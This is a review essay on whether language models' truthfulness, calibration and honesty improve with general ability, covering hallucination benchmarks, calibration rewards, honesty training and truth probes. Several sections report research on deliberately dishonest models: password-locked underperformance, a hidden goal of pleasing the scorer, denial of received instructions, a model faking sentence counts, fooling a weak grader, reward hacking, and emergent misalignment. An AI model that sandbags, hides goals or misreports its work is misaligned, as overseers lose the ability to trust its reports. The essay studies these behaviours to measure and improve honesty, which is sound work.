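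Newer and stronger models don't do better on every test. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against a known artificial world, includes a set of twelve especially hard conditions. On these, OpenAI's older o3 hallucinated in 15.5% of cases, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning switched on. The differences are small, but the newer models don't show the large improvement one might expect from their greater general ability.

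### Web search as an add-on

The largest change in *HalluHard* came from web search, which reduced the average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. Each model's network was the same with and without search. Going from Anthropic's smallest model to its largest reduced the rate by about 20 points, compared with about 30 points from giving the largest model web search.

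Search was better at preventing invented sources than at preventing false accounts of real ones. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think the difference may come from the sources the models chose. Opus relied more on encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the links. Search also made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on legal questions and Opus slightly worse at programming.

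Search isn't an add-on in the strict sense, since it lets a model correctly answer questions that it otherwise couldn't. It resembles one because switching it on or off doesn't require retraining the model. The two models also got quite different benefits from the same kind of tool, so using it well seems to be partly an ability. The result shows that a product's truthfulness, like its capability, depends on more than its network.

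Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on abstention, with 350 short questions. Some were about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and others asked the same things about works the researchers had made up. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented works and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure real ones. The researchers suspect that models learn nothing about an invented title in training, but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. So models can often tell when they know nothing about a work, but they do much worse when they know a little, which Yona and colleagues also identify as the difficult case. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more and DeepSeek's model abstain less.

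### Knowledge and guessing measured separately

A single hallucination rate can fall because a model knows more or because it guesses less. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports the two separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects of economic importance. The version it launched in October 2026 has 3,000 questions and drops those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives three main figures:

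- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- Hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that it does *not* answer correctly. The rest of these are partial answers and abstentions.
- Net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54. Artificial Analysis also reports Fable 5.1's net score and Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate, and the remaining figures can be estimated from the definitions.

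| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but it also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three for accuracy or net score. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. This resembles OpenAI's example of the small model with no knowledge of Māori. The hallucination rate doesn't penalise a model for declining questions it could have answered.

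The hallucination rate is also somewhat unfair to knowledgeable models. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 30, for a rate of 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, its rate doubles to 50%, even though it makes the same errors. This can't account for the difference between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, since Fable gave many more wrong answers overall.

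The best models have improved considerably on both measures together. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the newly released Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a net score of only 13. The leader a year later scored 54 on a harder set of questions. But developers could see the leaderboard and had an incentive to train their models to guess less, so this improvement doesn't show that truthfulness follows from general ability.

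These results are also guaranteed to correlate somewhat with the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' own measure of general ability, because the index is partly calculated from them. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index and the absence of hallucination another 5%. A model that reduced its hallucination rate from 69% to 11% would therefore gain almost three points on the index even if nothing else about it changed.

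### Why the studies seem to disagree

These studies use "truthfulness" and related terms for at least three things. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the accuracy figure in AA-Omniscience measure whether a model has the right information, which clearly improves with general ability. MASK and the sycophancy test measure whether a model still gives the answer it would otherwise give when it is pushed toward another, and more capable models did no better or did worse. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience mostly measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, and a tiny model can beat a leading one on this measure. *HalluHard* tests both knowledge and how carefully a model uses its sources, which may explain why its hallucination rates fall with model size but remain high.

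The jingle fallacy, psychologists' term for giving two different things the same name, is the reverse of the jangle fallacy. It explains much of the apparent conflict here. TruthfulQA scores can rise with scale while honesty falls, so a developer who reports only TruthfulQA scores as evidence of "honesty" gives a misleading picture.

The correlation also depends on which models are compared. *Safetywashing* covers models from half a billion parameters to well over a hundred billion, a range so wide that differences in general ability outweigh almost every other difference. Today's leading models differ much less in ability, so developers' choices about when a model should guess are easier to see. The correlation can therefore be strong across all models but weak among the best ones.

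### What a correlation can show

Truthfulness and general ability could rise together across language models even if each has its own cause, just as taller schoolchildren read better because they are older. A developer that can afford a lot of computation can also afford careful data and extensive post-training, and newer models usually benefit from all three. Comparing base models rules out post-training as an explanation but not data quality, which may be why Amin's model families differ so much.

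In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues are impatient with verbal arguments about which properties are separate, and think researchers should measure instead. Such arguments did predict the correlations badly, but measurement isn't enough either. They couldn't determine from the correlations alone whether the Brier score or the RMS error was the better measure of calibration across models, so they decided by working out what each formula contains.

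A weak correlation with general ability also doesn't settle whether a trait is a capability or an add-on. Calibration error was only weakly correlated with accuracy, but self-knowledge may be an ability that ordinary training does little to improve. Results from early 2025 models are fairly strong evidence that honesty under pressure does not come automatically with general ability, even allowing for the flaws in MASK's scoring.

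A strong correlation doesn't show that two things are inseparable. Hazardous knowledge correlated with general ability even more strongly than TruthfulQA scores did, yet O'Brien and colleagues removed one kind of hazardous knowledge by filtering the training text, and their models kept their other abilities. To find out whether a model can lose its truthfulness and keep its other abilities, researchers have to reduce its truthfulness and measure those abilities.

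## Experiments that change a model's training or instructions

The most direct way to test whether truthfulness comes with ability is to change one and measure the other. Researchers retrain a model or reword its instructions, then compare its truthfulness and task scores before and after. If one changes while the other stays about the same, developers can't count on getting one with the other, although truthfulness may still be an ability that a model has to learn separately.

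Task scores rarely stay exactly the same, and calibration scores depend partly on accuracy, so comparisons are most useful when accuracy hardly changes.

### What post-training removes

An early result came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which documented that training on human feedback damages calibration, even when accuracy improves, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026). As an illustration rather than a full survey, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Still, most of the evidence now comes from smaller models that outside researchers can retrain.

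The studies below don't all measure the same kind of confidence. "Confidence" can mean the probability a model gives to the words of its answer, a percentage it states, or the hedging a reader notices. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model may be well calibrated in one of these and badly in another, and that users never see the probabilities of the words.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on trivia questions, measuring confidence as the average probability of the words in the answer. One of the models, Olmo 2, has published checkpoints from several stages of post-training, and at every stage it was worse calibrated than the base model. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the calibration error. They group the answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group,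 and average the gaps. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 had an error of 21 percentage points.

The researchers then measured confidence using the probability that the *base* model gave to the words in the finished model's answers. The error fell to under 3 points. It also fell from 17 to 3 points for Llama 3.1 and from 34 to 11 for Qwen2.5. The answers were identical in both measurements, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the improvement. On another set of factual questions, though, using the base model's confidence reduced Olmo 2's error only from 45 points to 21.

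### Why right-or-wrong rewards make models overconfident

Much recent post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For maths and programming, the score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose that, for some type of question, the likelier of two answers is right 60% of the time. A model trained to imitate text learns to give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, so its probabilities match how often each answer is right. If the model is then rewarded with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, this mixture earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while always giving the likelier answer earns 0.60. Training therefore raises the model's accuracy from 52% towards 60%, but it also pushes the model's confidence in the likelier answer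 from 60% towards 100%, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) explain in *Know When You're Wrong* that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, both minimise a loss that is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. They add that reinforcement learning has no such target and keeps adding probability to whatever scores slightly better. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, unless training also rewards variety, a model can maximise a right-or-wrong reward by putting all its probability on a single correct response.

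Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model that had already had some post-training, with right-or-wrong rewards on maths problems. Its accuracy on five sets of competition and test problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98%. Its total calibration error fell from 31 to 25 points because it was right more often, but a measure restricted to groups of overconfident answers rose from 31 to 36 points. Whether this training "damages calibration" therefore depends on the measure used, but the model's higher confidence was no better a guide to which of its answers were right.

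Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found much the same with multiple-choice questions and content moderation, measuring confidence as the probability the model gave its final choice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded models based on whether their answers were right improved accuracy, but confidence stayed near 100%. To find out why, the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the models before this training. In 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, depending on the model and the task, the final choice had a probability above 99%. Reinforcement learning can only favour some of a model's responses over others, and almost none of these responses had lower confidence.

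They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to that choice in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the last token merely extracts the conclusion of the reasoning and carries no information about whether the reasoning is good. Some of the overconfidence found in reasoning models may therefore come from looking for doubt in the wrong place, but this doesn't help a user who reads only the confident final answer.

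### Rewards for calibration

If a reward can make a model overconfident, a different reward may correct it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a percentage after each answer and added a Brier penalty to the usual score:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 100%, the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which averages 0.40. If it honestly states 70%, the reward is 0.91 for a right answer and −0.49 for a wrong one, which gives a higher average of 0.49.

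A model that has probability p of being right and states confidence q receives an average reward of p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, so the model maximizes its reward by stating its real chance of being right. Because p² increases with p, it must also give the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both points.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from two paragraphs. They deleted one or both paragraphs from some questions so that the model would sometimes have good reason for doubt. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

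| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On HotpotQA, the two rewards produced almost equally accurate models, but the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error twelve times as large. On the other tests, this reward also made calibration worse while hardly changing accuracy. The better model's calibration error on those tests was still large, at 21 points, and Damani and colleagues note that even this model sometimes had high confidence in several contradictory answers.

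The base model's poor results don't contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated. That finding concerns the probabilities a model assigns to answers, whereas this model had to state a percentage, which its pretraining had not prepared it to do accurately.

The Brier penalty has to have the right weight relative to the reward for correct answers. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested a reward consisting only of the penalty. A model can avoid this penalty entirely by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, and accuracy fell to almost zero. If the reward includes correctness but counts the penalty twice, a model with a chance p of being right can expect at best p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions the model scores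 higher by giving a wrong answer at 0% confidence, which scores zero. With this reward, accuracy fell from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest of their altered HotpotQA questions and from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest. With the penalty counted once, accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of its original level at each difficulty.

Tan, Lin and colleagues call this giving up "confidence reward hacking", which is a little harsh. Some of the models' answers were "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is arguably how a model that is 30% sure should respond. The same would happen under the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues recommend, with a penalty of one point for each error. But this reward gives a deliberately false answer the same score as "Unknown". Tan, Lin and colleagues also prove that the single-weight Brier reward is an average of Kalai and colleagues' scores over every possible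 confidence threshold, with more weight on the lenient thresholds.

### Where calibration costs accuracy

Later studies disagree about whether Damani and colleagues' reward is as harmless as it looked. When Ma and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a right-or-wrong reward. On one programming test, it was 26.7% instead of 32.0%. To explain the lower scores, they prove that while a model is overconfident, the change that would most improve its accuracy also worsens its calibration. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible result of training, because a model may have trouble reaching that result.

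Ma and colleagues avoided most of the loss in accuracy by rewarding the reasoning and answer only for correctness and the stated percentage only for calibration. On the AIME problems, accuracy was 41.6% and calibration error was 19 points, compared with an error of 52 points under the right-or-wrong reward.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, started from the same model and found no loss of accuracy. Average accuracy on eight maths tests was 65.3% with Damani and colleagues' reward and 64.2% with the right-or-wrong reward, and the two were equal on eight other tests. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 problems, so the loss that Ma and colleagues found there amounts to about two problems, although they sampled each problem eight times and also found a loss on programming. Whether accuracy falls probably depends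 on the details of training, because both teams should have found a loss if accuracy and calibration were inherently in conflict.

Wang, Luo and colleagues found a different limit. Before reinforcement learning, the models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, though many of their answers were wrong. Training can't reward a low figure that the model never gives. Even after training with the Brier penalty, the model mostly gave one of a few high figures. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

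Their remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If the model answers 30 of the 50 correctly, a success rate of 60%, the correct answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. They then train on an equal number of examples for each target. With this step, the calibration error after reinforcement learning was 9 points instead of 14 on maths and 18 instead of 31 on the other tests. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both.

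Fine-tuning can also repair calibration afterwards. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on seven kinds of task and reduced its average calibration error from 16 points to 3. To preserve the model's skill at maths and trivia, they had to use its own correct solutions as examples. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with this method, but fell to 83.1% when they used the solutions supplied with the problem set. A drop in accuracy after calibration training may therefore come from the examples and have little to do with calibration.

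These results fit the add-on view quite well, since training can remove calibration and restore most of it while accuracy changes by a point or two. But the better rewards lowered the model's stated confidence and also helped it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, a skill it hadn't shown before. On HotpotQA, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50%, which is guessing, to 69%.

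### Training honesty directly

A miscalibrated model may be doing its best. To study dishonesty, researchers need models that state falsehoods while having the correct information. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a study from Anthropic, assembled five cases:

- Claude Sonnet 3.7 answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user hints at a harmful purpose, and correctly when the user doesn't.
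- A retrained Sonnet 3.7 solves maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password.
- Another retrained Sonnet 3.7 obeys instructions written in a simple cipher but denies having received any.
- A retrained Claude Haiku 3.5 pursues a hidden goal, which is to please the model that scored it in training, and denies this too.
- Sonnet 3.7 answers questions from the MASK benchmark, where the prompt puts it under pressure to lie.

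The researchers ruled out any method that required knowing the right answers in these five cases, because they reasoned that honesty matters most where people can't check what a model tells them. So they trained the models on unrelated confessions. In one, the model is a drivers' assistant that has been told to play down dangerous faults. It tells a driver with grinding brakes that the car should be fine, and when the driver asks whether that was honest, it admits that it wasn't.

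On average, this training raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that told the model it was in an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Further training on ordinary web text, code or instructions had much less effect, so the gain didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie. With honesty training and the prompt combined, about 80% or more of responses were honest in three of the five cases. The hidden goal was the hardest to get the models to reveal. In that case, honesty training produced honest responses 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting.

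Wang, Treutlein and colleagues argue that new knowledge can't explain the improvement. Confessions about brakes contain no information about ciphers or competition maths, so the models must already have had what they needed. By the standard in OpenAI's 2021 Codex paper, they were capable of honesty but lacked the disposition. This is some of the best evidence that a model can have one without the other. The evidence is weaker in the password case, because that model had learned to imitate a less able one and, as the researchers concede, may not have recognised its wrong solutions as wrong. Three of the five models had also been deliberately trained to lie or conceal information, which may be easier to undo than dishonesty that develops by itself. The study mainly measured honesty and lie detection, so it doesn't show that all the models' other abilities stayed the same.

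OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately from the answer itself. A version of GPT-5 Thinking first answers the user and then, on request, writes a report on its answer. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the report only for honesty, and the report doesn't affect the answer's score, so a model that cheated is rewarded for admitting it.

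One user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model failed and wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences to make it look as though it had succeeded. It admitted in its report that the counts were wrong.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That percentage includes cases in which the model did nothing wrong, so if it had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to nearly 9% of its violations. OpenAI found that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, for example when the model hadn't noticed its mistake, so an honest report still depends on the ability to recognise errors.

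In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The main model learned to fool the scorer with its answers, and a stronger judge rated those answers lower as training went on. The same training made the model's answers less honest but its confessions more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a story that will convince the scorer. This may not hold for much more capable models, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Confessions also don't prevent bad behaviour, so they don't help a user who reads only the main answer.

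### Honesty lost as a side effect

Other experiments suggest that honesty isn't so easy to isolate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or factual questions. Afterwards, when asked a selection of unrelated questions, the model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humanity. It also gave false answers to factual questions more often. The effect did not appear when the training examples had the same insecure code but the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

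The model learned to write insecure code in both versions, so that skill can't have been the cause. The versions differed in whether the code harmed a user who hadn't asked for it. A plausible explanation is that the model learned something about what kind of assistant it was, and its honesty changed along with the rest of its character.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues tried to give a model two personas, a default assistant and one that was always honest, so that developers could question the honest one. But training the honest persona also made the default assistant more honest, and the honest persona still sometimes lied. Training the assistant to lie at the same time, or giving the honest persona a very different writing style, didn't clearly separate the two personas.

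However, dishonesty doesn't always spread. When Anthropic trained models to lie about particular things, the training didn't reliably stop them from recognising those lies in a new conversation. Averaged over all five cases, including the two without such training, the models gave a false statement a higher score for falsehood than a true one 82% of the time.

If honesty depends partly on a model's wider character, it is still separable from task ability, since a model can change character and remain a competent programmer. But developers cannot add honesty without affecting other behavior. Training for an unrelated purpose may also make a model less honest, so developers may need to test for honesty after every change.

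### Instructions alone

Changing a model's instructions does not change its network, so the model must already be capable of any behavior the new instructions produce. For example, a coding agent might often fail to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file, but report most of them after a few lines are added to its instructions.

The agent's silence would then look very much like a disposition. But the instructions might also have prompted it to check for obstacles it would otherwise have overlooked, in which case part of the problem was attention. Either way, people who used the agent without these instructions couldn't count on the improvement.

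The right prompt seems to be enough to make a model admit a fact it knows, but putting an accurate number on its uncertainty takes training. Damani and colleagues told the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to analyse its uncertainty before giving a percentage, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of just 9 points even when they told it *not* to analyse its uncertainty. By contrast, some very odd prompts were surprisingly good at making Anthropic's dishonest models honest. In one, the model writes as an author who explains how he composes an AI assistant's lines.

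### Whether post-training adds anything

People who see truthfulness as part of capability can accept most of these results and still object to calling it an add-on. They think a model gets its knowledge, and its ability to recognize the limits of that knowledge, from pretraining, and that post-training only hides these or brings them out again.

*BaseCal* contains strong evidence that post-training apparently stops a model from using the information it needs for calibrated confidence, but does not erase it. As well as consulting the base model directly, Tan, Yang and colleagues trained a simple linear map from the finished model's last internal layer to the base model's, without using any information about which answers were correct. Confidence calculated through this map had an error of about 3 points on trivia for Olmo 2, nearly as good as consulting the base model. However, the map learned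 from the base model, so it may have brought some of that model's calibration with it.

Some of Damani and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. After right-or-wrong training, the model's stated confidence in its HotpotQA answers did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the probabilities it gave to the words in those answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, slightly more often than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier penalty did. On HotpotQA, then, the new reward mostly taught the model to state the confidence that its word probabilities already indicated.

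This explanation works less well on maths. The word probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. When Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of the base model on thousands of marked solutions, the figure rose to 78%. That copy learned to judge solutions from feedback that pretraining hadn't given it in this form. Pretraining may have supplied the mathematical knowledge, but one could say the same about nearly every skill a model acquires later, including following instructions.

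The objection is most convincing for honesty under pressure, where confessions about car repairs were enough to make models admit unrelated facts. But it doesn't mean that honesty is automatic. Llama 3.1's base model could have matched its confidence to its success rate on trivia to within about 3 points, yet the finished model's confidence was 17 points off.

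## Evidence from inside the models

A finished Olmo 2 model was badly overconfident about trivia, yet Tan, Yang and colleagues calculated much more accurate confidence estimates from its last internal layer. Other researchers have looked inside models for a signal of whether a statement is true. If a model's internal state separates true statements from false ones but its answers don't, the model has learned the facts, and the fault lies in how it turns them into answers.

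### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations without changing the model. They run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations h, and choose weights w and a constant b so that the truth score, w·h + b, is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the further along it a statement's activations lie, the higher its truth score.

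Researchers usually report how often a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, and 0.5 on this ranking score is chance.

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model asked whether Sting, who sang in a band called The Police, is a police officer. The model assigns "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe on its activations assigns a 90% probability that "yes" is wrong.

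If a small adjustment is enough to make such a model give the right answer, then by the standard of OpenAI's Codex paper it was already capable of doing so and lacked only the disposition. If no adjustment works, it is hard to justify calling the model capable, even if the probe detects the right answer.

### The search for a truth direction

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to Alain and Bengio, who used them on image-recognition networks. Burns and colleagues (2022) then found directions in language models that separated true statements from false ones without labelled examples. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers to predict whether a statement was true. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a single direction could predict this, and that a direction learned on one subject often worked on another.

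One worry was that these probes had learned only patterns in wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with a classifier that had access to the words but not the activations. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, it correctly classified 49% of statements about Spanish–English translations, which is chance, while Marks and Tegmark's probes correctly classified 97%. But other transfers failed. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one.

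Negation caused similar trouble, as Levinstein and Herrmann showed. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failures with a model that has two directions, which is roughly:

activation = average + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is the general truth direction, while t_P reverses its effect under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements finds the sum t_G + t_P, but the truth of negated statements lies along t_G − t_P. The product of the two is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so if t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks negated statements backwards.

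Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers isolate t_G. In *Social Priors* (2026), a direction found this way in Qwen3-32B still worked in 15 fine-tuned versions, with ranking scores between 0.94 and 1.00, so the further training had left it largely intact.

### Five kinds of truth

By 2025 some researchers had found truth directions that worked across many subjects, while others had found nearly unrelated directions for different tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both groups were right, because a model contains truth directions ranging from very general to very specific.

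They tested five kinds of truth: definitional (a triangle has three sides), empirical (water boils at 100°C at sea level), logical, fictional (Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical. They also built two tests of lying. In the first, which tested sycophancy, they asked Llama 3.3 70B a science question, then asked it again with a biography of a user who, for example, had a doctorate in mathematics and believed the answer was A. If the model dropped its original answer for the user's, they counted that as a lie. In the second, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user expected falsehoods, they counted a true statement as a lie.

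A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but its ranking score was only about 0.55 on both tests of lying. In the pretend-dishonesty test, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0 and one that tracked what the user expected would score near 1, so these probes tracked neither. A probe trained on all the data did well on every test, so a general direction exists, but training on only one kind of truth doesn't find it.

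Ying and colleagues removed the general directions to find the specific ones. They found the best direction v for all the data, replaced every activation h with h − (h·v)v to remove its component along v, and trained a new probe on the result. They repeated this to find several general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that were accurate for one kind of truth and close to chance for the rest.

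They then erased the information that predicted just one kind of truth. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own kind but stopped transferring to some of the others. So different kinds of truth partly share directions, and a lie detector trained on ordinary facts may miss a model that is flattering its user.

Post-training seems to have widened this separation. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophancy with a score of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, although Ren and colleagues found sycophancy in base models too.

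### Answers a model recognises but never gives

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much more factual knowledge models encode than they express in their outputs. They asked three models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and added the correct answer if it wasn't among them. To measure knowledge of a fact, they paired each correct answer with each wrong one and calculated K, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe.

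One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
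| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones. But its score for "Volvo Buses" is below one half, so it picks out the best answer available without rating it as probably right.

On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

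Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, which describes it better than lying does. The model can recognize the right answer when given it but can't produce it. To someone who asks the question in the ordinary way, the model lacks the ability to answer.

### How much is really hidden

Liu and colleagues had already warned against treating every disagreement between a probe and an output as a lie. They compared probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, which they call confabulation. The probe and the model also often did well on different questions. They use "deception" only for cases where the model is confidently wrong and the probe confidently right, and they make no claim about intent. Such cases were common in only one of the three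 sets.

Liu and colleagues found that probes were more accurate than the models' outputs largely because they were better calibrated. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, its probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. The output therefore contained some information that the probe had missed. The comparison also favoured the probes because they had training examples and the models had none. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets.

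CREAK, the set with many apparent deceptions, consists of statements to be judged true or false. GPT-J was right on 50.4% of them, about chance, while its probe was right on 71.0%. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would change this result. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) report an experiment that suggests how a prompt could matter so much. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, although a probe on its activations had a ranking score of 0.96.

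When a model is asked whether a conclusion is valid, it answers "YES" if its score for "YES" is higher than its score for "NO". Suppose the difference is about 6 for valid conclusions and about 4 for invalid ones. The model then always answers "YES", but requiring a difference above 5 instead of above 0 would make every answer correct. The real model didn't separate valid from invalid conclusions so cleanly, but changing only this threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. By the Codex standard, the model was already capable of the task.

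Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. Without any probe, the difference between the scores for "YES" and "NO" had a ranking score of 0.89, and 0.98 in an 8-billion-parameter model. They also asked a model where an ant ends up after a long series of moves on a grid. The probe scored only 0.58 on this task, probably because the model hadn't worked out the answer and there was nothing to recover.

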